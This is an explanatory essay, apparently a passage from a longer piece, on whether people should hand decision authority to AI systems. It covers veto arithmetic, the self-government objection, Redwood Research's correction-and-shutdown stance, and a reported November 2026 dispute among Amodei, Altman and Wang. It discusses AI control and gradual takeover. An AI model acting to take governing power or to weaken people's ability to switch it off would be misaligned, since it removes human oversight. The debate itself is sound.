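Letting people veto an AI system's decisions can also be worthwhile when their judgment is worse than the system's, if some mistakes do far more harm than others. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions and one is bad. People veto 5% of the good decisions, losing 1 unit of value each time, and have a 50% chance of vetoing the bad one. The mistaken vetoes lose about 50 units, and on average the veto prevents half the harm from the bad decision, so it is worth having if that decision would do more than 100 units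 of harm. A chess beginner has almost no chance of spotting Magnus Carlsen's rare mistakes, and people would have to be better than that at spotting the system's worst decisions, which is doubtful when they can't check its work.

The other main objection is that people have a right to govern themselves, even if someone else would govern them well. Bentham's Bulldog answers that citizens already hand decisions to elected representatives, and that democratic participation may matter only because it leads to good decisions. People could also keep control of the solar system while AI systems decide what to do with the rest of the universe. But voters can replace their representatives, so the comparison would be fairer if people could also take power back from AI systems. The post recommends a legal way to do this if the handover happens early.

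Redwood Research would leave long-run questions of value, such as how to govern the Earth, to people. AI systems would deal with the immediate dangers and remain open to correction and shutdown. People would give up any better moral judgement the systems might have, at least for a time. But people could still hand over these decisions later, when they know more, whereas a mistaken handover might be permanent.

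### The dispute of November 2026

Axios covered this disagreement in late November. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) cited unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, who said some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. The article also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He had also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

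Rival executives had been arguing for human control without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that people shouldn't accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, told Mills that it is extremely common for people in AI safety circles to expect a handover, though not all of them welcome it.

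Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports his argument that people should never give up self-determination or legitimate government to become safer or more efficient. He compared this to old arguments about autocracy, which he said would be wrong even if it made decisions more efficiently. He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he didn't address his earlier remarks. Axios stood by its report.

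Amodei's distinction is close to the one between checkable and uncheckable work. Supporters of handing decisions over to AI often cite self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive less once statistics show the cars are safer. That is a good argument about cars, because people can count crashes, but it gives little support to letting AI govern, because people can't count bad policies in the same way and disagree about which policies are bad.

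Mills cites a 2024 interview in which Amodei suggested that AI systems might lead research and give human scientists orders. Choosing which diseases to study is part of leading research, but it also decides who gets help first. If AI systems make enough choices like this, they will shape society even though nobody put them in charge of it.

Castro points out that the two sides agree on more than their language suggests. Altman and Amodei both say they want people to remain in control, and both run companies that are automating more and more work. In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), Amodei accuses his rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". The journalist Garrison Lovely makes a similar complaint about Amodei in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely,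 2026). He argues that democratic control is incompatible with building machines to replace people, because nobody voted for that and nobody would.

Voters could object to a project like that because they can see what it is, but they would find it harder to object to a decision whose reasons they couldn't follow. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. Parliaments might then keep all their current legal powers, including the power to switch an AI system off, but have to ask the system whether to use that power.
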